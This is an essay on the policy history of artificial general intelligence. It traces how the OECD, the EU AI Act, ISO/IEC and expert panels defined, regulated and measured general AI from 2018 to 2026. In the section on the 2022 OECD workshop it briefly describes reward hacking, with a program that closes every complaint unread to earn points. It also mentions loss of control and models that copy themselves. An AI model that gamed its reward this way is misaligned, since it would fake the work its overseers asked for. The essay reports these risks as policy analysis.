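The advantage of this approach is that the Recommendation would cover an AGI as soon as it appeared, without governments first having to agree on whether it was one. The rule that people should make the final decision in matters of life and death also applies to systems of any ability, unlike UNIDIR's argument from brittleness. The disadvantage is that governments get no signal to do more as systems become more capable. IEEE's review boards would have had a list of trigger events to signal this, and a state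 that wanted a similar list would have had to write its own.

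## What the first rules and standards did with general AI, 2018 to 2024

OECD governments wrote rules that would cover AGI without defining it, and UNESCO's member states did the same two and a half years later. The European Union and the standards bodies ISO and IEC also had to decide which machines their texts applied to. Early accounts of AGI as hypothetical and far off may have affected these choices. Such influence is documented if a later text repeats the earlier wording, if the same people worked on both, or if the drafters gave the earlier view as a reason. Otherwise, a link is only an inference. Shared membership is the weakest evidence of the three, since a person can sit on a committee without shaping its text.

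### The OECD's definition of an AI system

In May 2018 the OECD's digital committee agreed to form a group of experts to work out principles for AI. The group, called AIGO, had more than 50 members from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society. It met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. In November 2018 it set up a subgroup to describe what an AI system is. According to the OECD's list of participants, the subgroup's moderators were Marko Grobelnik, an AI researcher from Slovenia, and Javier Juárez Mojica, a commissioner at Mexico's telecommunications regulator.

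According to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Society*, the subgroup wanted a description that was technically accurate, not tied to any particular technique and applicable to "short- and long-term time horizons". The subgroup took the structure from a standard AI textbook. In this structure, sensors collect data from the environment, "operational logic" uses the data to pursue objectives, and actuators change the environment. In a credit-scoring system, the data are people's repayment histories and a set of rules, the logic is a statistical model, and the resulting score affects who gets a loan.

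The 2019 definition covers any machine-based system that pursues "human-defined objectives" by making predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect a real or virtual environment. It allows for different degrees of autonomy and sets no minimum level of ability or breadth, so it includes both a credit-scoring program and a machine that could do every job in a bank.

The experts probably meant to include AGI, since they wanted a definition for the long term and the same chapter gives AGI as an example of "possible longer-term developments". They may also have been thinking of new techniques for building narrow systems.

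Nicolas Miailhe and Cyrus Hodes, whose essay the OECD drew on for its account of AGI, were members of AIGO. Other members included Susumu Hirano, who had promoted Japan's principles in Paris, and staff from OpenAI and DeepMind. But the definition of an AI system includes none of the AGI abilities listed in Box 1.1, although the OECD printed both in the same chapter.

Like the "given" goal in the European expert group's definition, the phrase "human-defined objectives" seems to exclude a machine that chooses its own objectives.

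Governments adopted the definition on 22 May 2019 as part of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). A month later, leaders of the G20 group of large economies welcomed principles drawn from it. The Recommendation's principles on safety, transparency and accountability apply to every AI system, whatever its ability, with no separate provision for AGI. The OECD said it wanted a text "flexible enough to stand the test of time", and governments acknowledged in the preamble that future applications might be hard to foresee. Both are good reasons to avoid an ability threshold, even if AGI is near.

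### How researchers and policy documents defined AI

Many policy documents of the time compared AI with people, which the OECD had avoided. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2019), presented at a conference in February 2020, compared the definitions in such documents with those that AI researchers preferred. It recommended the OECD's definition as a model.

They sorted definitions by whether they compared machines with humans or with an ideal, such as achieving a goal as well as possible, and by whether they concerned thinking or behaviour. For example, "making computers do things that require intelligence when done by humans" is about human behaviour. A definition based on ideal behaviour might describe a system that analyses its surroundings and acts to achieve specific goals.

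| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| 18 researchers who wrote their own definition, from a survey of 98 | 72% used an ideal |
| Second survey, of 86 researchers | 65% preferred an example based on an ideal |
| Definitions in 40 policy documents, 2017 to 2019 | 57% emphasised comparison with humans |
| The same 40 documents | 15 gave no definition of AI |

Krafft and colleagues argued that comparisons with humans best fit hypothetical future machines, so officials who rely on these comparisons may overlook technology already in use. They gave the example of automated licence-plate readers. In the first survey, 80% of researchers agreed that these were AI, but an earlier study of city governments had found that employees did not think so. A city that passed an AI law with humanlike machines in mind might therefore never apply it to the plate readers on its police cars.

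The difference between the groups is probably real, though the evidence is uneven. Eighteen definitions is a very small sample, and the two people who classified them initially agreed on only 56% of them. The second survey is better evidence because it asked more researchers directly. The policy documents came from companies and campaign groups as well as governments, so they are an imperfect guide to what officials thought. The study's example of an ideal-behaviour definition came from the European Commission.

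Krafft and colleagues also found the word "human" in 28% of the researchers' definitions and 62% of those in policy documents. Counting this word is a crude way to identify comparisons with humans, because it would include the OECD definition they recommended, which refers to "human-defined" objectives.

The research did not measure whether the wording of a definition affected what governments did. A definition that mentions people can still cover ordinary software. For example, a British House of Commons committee described AI as algorithms that simulate "elements of human behaviour such as learning, reasoning and classification", which would include a spam filter. The surveyed researchers did not dismiss long-term risks. In the first survey, 42% agreed that a potential existential threat was relevant to AI research, compared with 82% for economic inequality and 83% for oppression and discrimination.

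A definition based on function is still the better choice for a rule that has to cover licence-plate readers. But it gives a regulator no way to distinguish a licence-plate reader from general AI, so a law that needs this distinction must make it outside the definition. Aspen Digital's handbook for lawmakers, *Defining Technologies of our Time AI 2026* (2026), similarly says that there is no single correct definition of AI and that each choice affects a law's scope and enforcement.

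### The 2023 revision and the spread of the wording

OECD governments revised the definition on 8 November 2023, mainly because of generative AI. They replaced "human-defined objectives" with "explicit or implicit objectives". The OECD's *What is AI?* explains that engineers may train a language model to imitate human writing without knowing what objectives are implicit in the data. The OECD maintained that objectives can always be traced back to a human, but accepted that some systems develop their own sub-objectives or set objectives for other systems.

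The OECD revised the wording to suit existing language models. The revision also made the definition much easier to apply to an AGI that chose its own goals, though the OECD did not give this as a reason.

The new definition also mentions "adaptiveness after deployment". Some systems keep learning in use and may gain abilities their developers did not foresee, so a safety test at launch may no longer be valid a year later. The OECD notes that a regulator would then need assurance about every future version of the system, which is much harder to obtain than for a system that stays the same. The European expert group had raised an extreme form of this problem in its footnote on self-improving AGI.

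In May 2024 governments revised the Recommendation again, adding that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. Japan may have influenced this addition, since it had proposed a principle of controllability in 2016 and Hirano was in AIGO, but the OECD attributes the addition to safety concerns and does not mention Japan.

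The definition of an AI system spread widely. ISO and IEC used a similar one in their standard *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), and so did the European Union in its AI Act, the first broad law on AI.

| Text | Objectives | Outputs | Learning after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "Human-defined" | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Not mentioned |
| European Commission's proposal for the AI Act, 2021 | "Human-defined" | Content, predictions, recommendations, decisions | Not mentioned |
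| ISO/IEC, 2022 | "Human-defined" | Content, forecasts, recommendations, decisions | Not mentioned |
| OECD, 2023 | "Explicit or implicit" | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions | Systems vary |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "Explicit or implicit" | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions | Possible |

The OECD (2024) reported to its governing Council that the AI Act and the Council of Europe's treaty on AI had adopted the OECD's updated definition. The wording supports this, and the Council of Europe's *AI Systems* says that the treaty's drafters drew on the OECD text. The drafters wanted a definition that was legally precise but flexible enough to survive "future technological developments".

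The OECD probably borrowed some wording too, since the Commission and ISO/IEC both included "content" among the outputs before it did. Two Commission officials were members of AIGO, and Wael Diab, who chaired the ISO/IEC committee on AI, contributed to AIGO's subgroups. This is the best-documented case of an early OECD text on AI shaping later rules, and the wording that spread did not mention AGI.

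### Why the AI Act first had no place for general-purpose AI

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Some critics thought its definition of AI was too broad, and Ruzzi (2021) reports that Paul Nemitz, an adviser in the Commission's justice department, defended the wording at a panel discussion. But the definition determined only whether the law covered a system. A company's duties depended mostly on the system's "intended purpose", the use the provider described in its instructions and advertising.

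A program for marking exams or sorting job applications was high-risk, so its provider would have to test it, document it and allow for human oversight. The provider of a spam filter would have almost no obligations. This is a sensible way to regulate products with one use, because the harm a program can do depends greatly on where people use it.

A language model can be used for many purposes. Suppose a large company sells one for writing and answering questions. The company has not named a high-risk purpose, so it has few duties. A small firm then turns the model into a tool for sorting job applications and becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The small firm is responsible for training data it has never seen, and the large company, which chose the data, does not have to tell it anything. Making the large company responsible for every possible use would solve this problem, but nearly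 every language model would then be high-risk.

In November 2021 Slovenia, which was chairing the EU governments' negotiations on the AI Act, proposed the first article on general-purpose AI. It would have mostly kept such systems outside the Act unless someone gave them a purpose that the Act regulated. In December 2022 the governments agreed on a stricter version that would extend some of the requirements for high-risk systems to general-purpose ones. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed separate duties for "foundation models", meaning models trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks.

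The governments and the Parliament meant different things by "general." The governments' text gave speech recognition and translation as examples of general-purpose functions, so a system could qualify by doing one thing in many settings. The Parliament's definition of a foundation model required a wide range of tasks.

### General-purpose AI in the final law

The final Act of 2024 is closer to the Parliament's version. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into many other systems. A typical case, according to the Act, is a model trained on large amounts of data that learns from the data itself instead of from human labels. The definition excludes models that developers use only for research or prototypes before release.

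This definition is based on breadth and does not compare the model with people. MediaLaws' *Paving the path towards general purpose AI systems regulation* warned readers not to confuse general-purpose AI with AGI. A model could meet the legal definition by writing passable poems, contracts and computer code, even if it did all of them worse than a professional.

A model's legal category depends on the range of tasks it can do. *The EU AI Act Footnotes (3)* (2025) gives the example of image segmentation, which means marking out the objects in a picture. A large general model and a small specialised one may do this equally well, but only the large one is a general-purpose model. This distinction is reasonable if the law is meant to address the unpredictable range of uses, since nobody can turn the specialised model into a tool for sorting job applications.

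"Significant generality" is vague, so officials have turned to measures of size. The Act's preamble suggests that a model has significant generality if it has at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and developers trained it in the typical way. In guidelines of July 2025, the Commission added an indicative threshold of 10²³ training operations for models that can generate language, images or video. These measures exclude some models that experts might include. For example, Tech Policy Press' *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act* lists BERT, a 2018 Google language model, as an example of what the Act covers, but BERT's larger original version had only about 340 million parameters.

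Providers of general-purpose models generally have to document them and give information to the companies that build on them. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from both duties, unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Austrian regulator RTR explains that a model becomes an AI system only when someone adds components such as a user interface. Duties can therefore begin with the company that trained the model, which fixes much of the problem in the recruitment example.

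The Act imposes stricter duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", who must evaluate the models, reduce their risks and report serious incidents. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, which would take a computer performing a billion billion operations per second about 116 days. The provider can argue that its model does not belong in the group, and the Commission can add models below the threshold or change the threshold.

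Computing power is an imperfect measure of ability. A better training method can produce an equally capable model with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold will gradually miss more of the models it was meant to cover. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* describes the new rules as a shift from reacting to harm towards anticipating it, but questions how well they will keep up with technology. Still, the threshold gives governments a signal to do more as models grow, which the OECD and UNESCO texts lack.

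Some of the fears about AGI also returned with these rules, although the Act never mentions AGI. In 2019, the Commission's expert group had reduced self-improving AI to a disputed example in a footnote. Five years later, the preamble to this binding law listed models that copy themselves or train other models as examples of systemic risks, and mentioned problems of control.

### Did treating AGI as remote cause the gap?

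The gap in the 2021 proposal may stem from the earlier view that AGI was a distant prospect. In 2018 the Commission's experts had classed every existing system as narrow, and purpose-based rules suit narrow systems. Two Commission officials had also taken part in AIGO, whose work the OECD published alongside its description of AGI as hypothetical.

A better-documented explanation is that the Commission was adapting a familiar method of regulation from European product law. EU medical device rules had used "intended purpose" since 1993, defining it as the use the manufacturer gives on the label, in the instructions or in promotional material. The Commission's 2021 wording was very similar, and it would have had reason to adapt this method whatever it thought about AGI.

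The technology was also new. OpenAI began offering its language model GPT-3 to selected customers in June 2020, ten months before the proposal. Officials who had spent years consulting on facial recognition and recruitment software had little experience with a product that companies could adapt to almost anything.

The history of the negotiations further weakens the case against the early view of AGI. Slovenia proposed its article a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Nobody had to change their mind about AGI to see the problem, because even a government that believed human-level machines were a century away could notice that GPT-3 had no single purpose. An official who expected AGI within ten years might still have copied the medical device rules.

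GPT-3 fit neither of the expert group's categories, narrow AI and general AI, and officials used to thinking in those terms may have been slower to see that they needed another. A drafting paper from 2020 or early 2021 would support this if it showed someone proposing rules for multi-purpose systems and a colleague replying that general AI was still far off. Without evidence of that kind, the effect of the early framing on the AI Act remains an inference, and product law explains the proposal better.

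### The ISO/IEC definition of general AI

ISO and IEC defined AGI in their terminology standard of July 2022. The standard uses "general AI", "AGI" and "artificial general intelligence" interchangeably for a type of AI system that "addresses a broad range of tasks with a satisfactory level of performance". It defines narrow AI as a type of AI system that is "focused on defined tasks to address a specific problem". Under this definition, general AI does not have to match humans, learn from experience or be creative.

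In a note to the definition, the committee adds that people often use AGI "in a stronger sense", for systems that can perform "all tasks that a human can perform". It did not make this much stricter meaning a requirement. Elsewhere in the standard, ISO/IEC specifies that tasks can be physical or cognitive, so an AGI in the stronger sense would have to do physical work, such as fixing a roof, as well as cognitive work, such as designing one.

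The main definition, by contrast, is too easy to meet. ISO/IEC does not say how many tasks make a broad range or who decides whether performance is satisfactory. Its examples of tasks include classification, ranking and clustering (sorting data into groups of similar items), all of which an ordinary statistics program does well. The committee almost certainly did not mean to call such a program AGI, but the wording does not clearly exclude it.

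The standard's treatment of AI systems as a whole is clearly linked to the OECD's. The two share the phrase about human-defined objectives, and an annex to the standard compares its account of an AI system's life cycle with the OECD's. But the only thing the standard's entry on general AI shares with Box 1.1 is the contrast with narrow AI, which was already common. The committee does not seem to have used the OECD's list of abilities.

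The ISO/IEC definition of AGI is much closer to the EU's later definition of a general-purpose AI model, which must also perform a wide range of tasks competently. The warning against confusing general-purpose AI with AGI is therefore sound if AGI means a machine that equals people, but much weaker under the ISO/IEC definition. A company that adds a user interface to a general-purpose model has arguably built an AGI under the ISO/IEC standard, though EU law avoids the term.

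ISO/IEC is updating the standard to cover generative AI. Its draft amendment, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025), adds entries for large language models and foundation models, the latter of which developers can use for or adapt to "a wide range of tasks in one or more domains". Because one domain is enough, a model that did many different jobs with medical scans could be a foundation model without being general in any ordinary sense. The draft does not change the 2022 definition of general AI.

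Voting on the draft closed in November 2025, and a standards catalogue lists March 2027 as the publication date. The committee registered a second amendment in October 2025, according to the project entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology — Amendment 2* (2025). The entry does not give the amendment's subject.

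## The OECD plans for AGI and begins to measure it, 2022 to 2026

On 20 October 2022, six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the OECD held a closed workshop on future risks from AI. The workshop was part of a wider OECD project on existential risks, meaning dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. In 2019, OECD staff had described AGI mainly to explain what their book would leave out. At the workshop, they asked people from the leading AI companies which developments would bring AGI closer.

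### The workshop of October 2022

Eleven outside experts and nine OECD staff took part, according to the OECD summary. The outside experts included Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, Joslyn Barnhart and Rohin Shah of DeepMind, and Jade Leung of OpenAI. Most of the others worked for groups concerned with extreme or long-term risks, such as the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the Asilomar conference, and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute.

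The experts agreed that AI would probably pass an important milestone towards AGI when it began to act in the world. They were thinking of a foundation model connected to something like the internet and combined with reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for good actions and penalises it for bad ones. Such a system could edit a document, work out who needed to see it and write to them. It might also do things its user had not intended.

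They also proposed a simple test of whether a language model writes below, at, above or far above the human level. Applying it is harder, because someone has to choose which humans to compare the model with.

Another milestone was large amounts of reliable training data. Much of AI depended on people to label examples, which was slow. A program that understood momentum and impact might instead infer why someone was hurt in a car crash.

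The most original suggestion was to treat safety problems as milestones. One such problem is reward hacking, in which a program earns its reward without doing what its designers wanted. A customer-service program that earns a point for every complaint it closes might close them all unread. The experts thought that such failures in narrow systems were small versions of the problems AGI researchers feared, so governments could learn from tracking them. The milestones that researchers gave the White House in 2016, such as a robot that does all the routine cleaning in a house, measured only ability. Safety milestones would also show whether people's control over AI was improving as fast as AI itself, and the experts concluded that it was not.

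The summary neither defines AGI nor gives a date for it. Participants agreed that future AI could produce critical risks, "including potential existential risks", and that these merited governments' attention. They thought narrow systems could pose such risks too. They argued that many of the risks grow steadily as AI becomes more capable and more widely used, so governments should deal with them early. This argument differs from the White House's. If the danger rises gradually, governments have reason to act without knowing whether or when AGI will arrive.

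In a note under the list of participants, the OECD called the meeting "an initial scoping discussion" among experts focused on long-term risks and promised broader input later. People who specialize in extreme risks usually agree that those risks deserve attention, much as people who go to AGI conferences tend to expect AGI early, so the participants' agreement is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believed.

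Their choice of milestones deserves more weight because the company staff knew better than almost anyone what the next systems would be able to do. The companies might have gained from making their products sound momentous, but the participants also urged governments to stop a few companies from gaining too much power over AI, which was not in the interest of Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI.

### The Expert Group on AI Futures

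In March 2023 the OECD discussed AGI at a public conference on AI and work. *AI Foresight*, the OECD's summary of the session, says AGI is "also referred to as General Purpose Artificial Intelligence". By then, EU governments had agreed on a draft law that counted translation and speech recognition as general-purpose functions. If the two terms meant the same thing, AGI already existed, although the session was supposed to discuss its "possible advent".

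The speakers were less interested in generality than the workshop's experts had been. The advances they expected included quantum computing, specialised chips and federated learning, in which many organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. None of these is a step towards AGI in particular. Pam Dixon of the World Privacy Forum said that as language models improve, they will have fewer flaws but people will become less able to find them, a point that applies to any very capable system.

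Soon afterwards, the OECD set up an Expert Group on AI Futures, chaired by Stuart Russell, Francesca Rossi of IBM and Michael Schönstein of the German labour ministry. In the group's concept note, the OECD described AGI as a point where AI "could exceed human-level intelligence" in a wide range of activities. This replaced the 2019 list of abilities with a comparison with humans. Under a strict reading, a machine that only equalled people would not qualify.

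The note also states that experts differ on the likelihood and timing of AGI, but that there is "broad consensus" that people should plan for it and reduce its risks well in advance. It cites no source for this consensus, which is very unlikely to have been the group's own finding because the OECD presented the note at the group's first meeting. The claim may have come from the 2022 workshop, whose participants had agreed on something similar.

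The first meeting, on 13 July 2023, put that consensus to a wider range of people. The group had 54 members from at least 21 countries. Seven of the workshop's eleven outside experts attended, but so did staff from the digital rights group Access Now and Virginia Dignum, who had reportedly threatened to leave the European Commission's expert group over its section on long-term risks. According to the OECD summary, members disagreed, as the wider field did, about the potential for AGI, whether it might pose existential risks, and how much attention such questions should get compared with the effects of narrow AI.

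Members could still have agreed that governments should do some planning for AGI, but they disputed how much. A "broad consensus" on planning is of little use to a ministry that has to decide whether to assign two officials or two hundred to the subject. The group did agree to describe its differences openly rather than force a moderate compromise.

That summer the OECD asked members to score 43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 policy solutions. According to the OECD's summary of the September meeting, members rated each from 0 to 10 for importance, and again for how much a group of like-minded governments could do about it. Staff also calculated how much the answers varied, which was a good decision because averages can hide disagreement. If half the members give a risk 10 and the other half give it 0, the average is 5, the same as if every member had given it 5.

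Respondents similarly rated the risk that humans lose control of AI as both one of the most important risks and one of the least important, according to the OECD's *The future of artificial intelligence* (2024), a chapter of that year's *Digital Economy Outlook*. The survey does not show why, because "importance" combined how bad an outcome would be with how probable it was. A low score could come from someone who thought loss of control impossible or from someone who thought it likely but manageable.

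Members ranked the lack of robust methods for aligning AI with human values among the most important risks. A member could consistently believe this and still give loss of control a low score, because a badly aligned program that recommends extreme videos does harm even if its owners can switch it off at any time.

### "A controversial concept"

In the 2024 chapter, the OECD called AGI "a controversial concept" and described it as machines whose intelligence equals or exceeds that of humans in many different contexts, so matching humans was now enough. According to the chapter, experts intensely debate AGI's timeline, definition and premise, and many think that focusing on it obscures the benefits and risks of systems that exist or soon will.

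Calling AGI "controversial" was accurate, but the word covers several disputes with different consequences. A person can consider AGI a muddled concept and still expect AI to become powerful enough to be dangerous, or find the concept clear and think such a machine is a century away. An official who reads only that AGI is controversial cannot tell which of these positions is common.

The members shared some policy preferences despite this dispute. They agreed most on legal liability for harm, a requirement for AI to disclose that it is AI, research on evaluating AI systems, bans on some uses, and controls on training and deploying high-risk models. Moratoriums and international declarations about AGI had less support. Controls on training could do more to limit the risks of AGI than a declaration would, and governments could adopt them without first agreeing on what AGI is.

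The 2022 workshop also clearly influenced this later, more prominent chapter. The workshop's experts had concluded that the rapid improvement in what AI can do "has not been matched by progress in assuring" its safety, and the chapter contains nearly the same sentence. It also repeats their view that no robust methods exist for aligning AI with human values, and attributes this to "a number of experts". Readers of the Outlook had no easy way to know how narrowly the OECD had chosen some of those experts.

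By June 2024 the group had more than 65 members, and AGI came up throughout its fifth meeting. According to the OECD summary, several members asked how governments could prepare if AGI arrived by 2027 or sooner, as some experts and company leaders predicted. These members wanted a separate programme of work on AGI. Others thought AGI already received too much attention, and one of them argued that big technology companies often drive the discussion to raise money.

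The companies' need for money is a reason to distrust their predicted dates for AGI, but not a reason to avoid asking what would happen if it arrived. A better argument for restraint was that the group had little time, since it planned to meet for only 90 minutes every six to eight weeks. As one member pointed out, narrow systems that never become AGI could still create enormous problems, and time spent on AGI would leave less for those. Another member suggested a middle course of studying "mediocre futures", in which a few abilities advance dramatically while problems such as invented facts remain.

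### How the capability indicators work

Meanwhile, the OECD's education researchers were developing a way to measure AI against human abilities. Staff had mentioned such a project at the 2022 workshop. On 3 June 2025 the OECD released a trial version of the result, the AI Capability Indicators. The work had taken five years and involved more than 50 outside experts.

The indicators are nine scales, each covering one human ability in five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and at level 5 AI can reproduce every aspect of the human ability. According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, experts look for the highest level at which AI performs reliably, using standard tests, competitions and studies of individual systems. Where no good test exists, as is often the case for creativity and social interaction, they rely on their own judgement.

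The launch ratings describe the best AI of November 2024. The weaknesses in the table come from the commentary in the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities*.

| Ability | Rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Poor analytical reasoning and invented facts |
| Social interaction | 2 | Limited perception of social situations and, in language models, no sense of identity |
| Problem solving | 2 | Unreliable on problems described in ordinary language |
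| Creativity | 3 | Language models stay close to existing human knowledge |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Difficulty with unfamiliar information and with evaluating its own knowledge |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | No gradual learning from experience in use |
| Vision | 3 | Difficulty with large changes in lighting or in the objects it looks for |
| Manipulation | 2 | Needs tidy, controlled surroundings |
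| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Unreliable at multi-step tasks and at working with people |

A hypothetical program that helps technicians repair lifts illustrates the scale for knowledge, learning and memory. At level 1, it can find the right page of the manual. (The OECD's example of a solved problem is the retrieval in Google Search.) At level 2, it can do more than retrieve information, but cannot yet do most of what level 3 requires. At level 3, it has learned what the manuals mean and can generalise well enough to give advice about a lift that none of them covers. But it learns nothing from the repair, so it will repeat any bad advice at the next lift.

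A level 4 program would learn a little from every repair and would recognise when it did not know enough to answer. A level 5 program would no longer invent facts, and it would learn and remember in all the ways a human technician does.

AI received its 3 on this scale because of language models. Hobbs explains in the OECD's 2026 paper on the future of AI that these models can appear to do better. Some can take in the equivalent of eight novels at once, but they lose this information when the session ends. Models can also keep notes in a database or acquire new knowledge through further training, which engineers usually have to start. It is debatable whether a good enough combination of these methods would count as learning from experience. In one of the paper's scenarios for 2030, AI still lacks fully flexible learning but approximates it "reasonably well", and receives a 4.

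### Level 5 as a test for AGI

The OECD suggests that level 5 on all nine scales could be a benchmark for human-level general intelligence. It describes the indicators as a "principled and cautious" way to measure progress towards AGI and contrasts them with Google DeepMind's definition of a superhuman AGI, a system that "outperforms 100% of humans" at every task. Nobody could test for such a system directly. The scales divide the problem into parts, and officials can follow them without interpreting test results. The scales can also show uneven progress, such as a model that knows more facts than any person but reasons badly, which a single score would misrepresent.

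The OECD also hopes that the indicators will help governments check claims by technology leaders, some of whom say that AGI is imminent. This is probably the indicators' best use. If a company announced that it had built AGI, a ministry could ask for evidence on each scale, and a weakness on any scale would count against the claim.

Because its benchmark sets nine conditions, the OECD is unlikely to declare AGI too early but could easily declare it too late. It describes AGI as AI that matches the full range of human "cognitive and social abilities", yet two of the benchmark's scales are about handling objects and operating robots. A machine could therefore meet the description but fail the benchmark because it handled objects poorly. Participants in the 2022 workshop worried about cyberweapons and mass manipulation, neither of which requires a machine to handle objects. A government can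 sensibly use the benchmark to judge claims about AGI, but it should not use it to decide when to start worrying about such risks.

A more basic problem is that the ratings describe the best AI performance across all systems, rather than the performance of any single system. The 3 for creativity comes from AlphaZero, which found surprising strategies in board games, while language models are typically at level 2. In social interaction, language models reached level 2 through their memory of earlier exchanges, and Sony's robot dog Aibo reached it with a body and some basic perception. Separate specialised systems could therefore take most of the scales to level 5 without any of them being general. The scale for robotic intelligence partly prevents this because it covers how well a system coordinates the full range of human abilities. Requiring one system to reach level 5 on every scale would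 be simpler.

The OECD also published two versions of the rule for awarding a level. In the chapter on method, AI must be able to perform all aspects of the ability up to that level, but in the overview of the ratings it needs to perform only most of them. The experts gave language models a 3 for language even though the models reasoned poorly, invented facts and did not learn while in use. Under the stricter rule, the models would have received a 2.

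Ratings of 2 and 3 were largely a consequence of the scales' design, because the experts placed what AI had already achieved on the lower levels and what remained difficult for it on the upper ones. The ratings therefore do not show that AI is about halfway to human ability, and a 2 in both manipulation and problem solving does not mean that AI is equally far from human ability in both.

The scales are also inconsistent with each other. On the knowledge scale, AI stops inventing facts only at level 5, but on the metacognition scale it can evaluate knowledge critically at level 3. Some scales compare AI with an average person and others with an expert. The objection in *The Relativity of AGI*, that there is no standard human to compare a machine with, therefore applies to each of the nine scales. The OECD acknowledges both inconsistencies and accepts that many researchers may disagree with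 its ratings.

The OECD avoided one difficulty in its earlier definition, which required an AGI to "perceive itself". It says its experts drafted a tenth indicator, for consciousness, but left it out of the release. A machine can therefore reach level 5 on every published indicator without anyone having to decide whether it has experiences.

The OECD planned to update the ratings at the beginning of 2026, but it does not appear to have published new ones. The official levels are thus still 2s and 3s, and they describe systems that are now two years old. The OECD has also begun to use the indicators for purposes beyond the debate about AGI. *The OECD AI exposure measure* compares AI's levels with what each occupation requires, to assess how AI may affect work over the next five to ten years. If the levels are too low, the method will make jobs look safer than they are.

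In the longer term, the OECD wants to rely less on expert judgement. It plans a monthly survey of experts and new tests for abilities that nobody measures well, with development starting in 2027. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* calls the goal "a PISA for AI", after the tests the organisation uses to compare 15-year-olds across countries.

### Four scenarios for 2030

Hamish Hobbs attended the 2022 workshop as an adviser at Longview Philanthropy and later presented possible futures to the expert group for the OECD's foresight unit. In February 2026 the OECD published a paper he drafted with colleagues there. The paper uses the indicators to describe four possible levels of AI in 2030. The last column of the table gives the length of software tasks that AI could finish on its own more than half the time, measured by how long they would take a human expert.

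| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Levels | Software tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | Does short, clearly defined tasks with a lot of human help | As in late 2024 | 4 hours |
| Progress Slows | A useful assistant, but people define the tasks and review important decisions | Language 4, the two physical scales 2, the rest 3 | 2 days |
| Progress Continues | Works on its own within broad limits and does many month-long professional tasks on a computer | Social interaction and the two physical scales 3, the rest 4 | 24 days |
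| Progress Accelerates | Matches or surpasses people in most or all cognitive work and revises its own strategic goals | The two physical scales 4, the rest 5 | More than a month |

The task lengths are extrapolated from work by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. METR found that the length of software tasks AI could complete half the time was doubling about every seven months. The paper's figures imply a length of about two hours in 2025. Eight more doublings, which would take until mid-2030, give 512 hours. This is close to the 24 days in the Progress Continues scenario if a day means 24 hours. For a person working eight hours a day, however, it is about three months of work, which is longer than the roughly one-month tasks in the paper's description of the scenario.

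In Progress Accelerates, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes seven months, any number of doublings would take less than 70 months in total, because 7 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 70. The length of task would become infinite in about 2031 if this pattern continued. The assumption may be reasonable for a few years, while AI helps to build better AI, but it cannot hold for much longer than the period to which the paper applies it.

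None of the four scenarios counts as AGI under the indicators, because even in the fastest, Progress Accelerates, AI does not reach level 5 in the physical abilities. Hobbs treats AGI as a variant of that scenario with a 5 on every scale. Superintelligence is another variant, with scores above 5 on all but the two physical scales. *A Definition of AGI* describes AGI in largely cognitive terms, and someone who considers it purely cognitive could reasonably say that it arrives in Progress Accelerates.

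In other variants, abilities are more uneven. In "Forgetful AI", for example, systems become creative and good at monitoring their own reasoning but still cannot retain what they learn after training. This scenario closely resembles the "mediocre futures" that a member of the expert group had proposed. The group reviewed the scenarios before publication.

The paper concludes that the evidence rules out none of the scenarios or variants, so the plausible range for 2030 runs from a plateau to AI that broadly surpasses people. Hobbs and colleagues interviewed nine experts, including Russell and Yoshua Bengio. These experts mostly expected the levels in the Progress Slows and Progress Continues scenarios, though some also considered superintelligence plausible by 2030. Others doubted that AI would match people even within decades.

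Seven years earlier, the OECD had written that AGI might come "perhaps sometime during the 21st century". It now considered AGI plausible within four years. The scenarios are more useful than that earlier statement because officials can check every year which one AI progress is matching.

But the paper assigns no probabilities, and "plausible" could mean one chance in three or one in fifty. In 2024 the OECD had begun working with the forecasting company Hypermind to estimate the probabilities of possible AI developments, so its staff knew what such numbers could add. Hobbs and colleagues thought the uncertainty was too great to give probabilities. That is a fair reason to distrust precise figures, but a wide range, such as 5% to 30%, would still have given governments more information than the word "plausible".

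The scenarios also started from old ratings, because the paper uses the levels of late 2024 as its baseline for 2025, although it reports major advances in between. AI systems achieved gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. In a test with tasks from 44 occupations, expert graders found the leading system's work as good as or better than a human's 47.6% of the time. The OECD's experts had rated problem solving at 2 partly because the first reasoning models, at the end of 2024, were still too unreliable. If AI had reached level 3 by the time Hobbs and colleagues wrote, a score of 2 in 2030 would make Progress Stalls a decline instead of a plateau.

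## International expert panels on AGI, 2023 to 2026

A few months after the OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures first met, governments held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. On 1 November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on the Bletchley Declaration about the dangers of advanced AI. The declaration addresses "frontier AI" and does not mention AGI. The governments described frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and at least match the most advanced models of the day, and they also included narrow systems with dangerous abilities.

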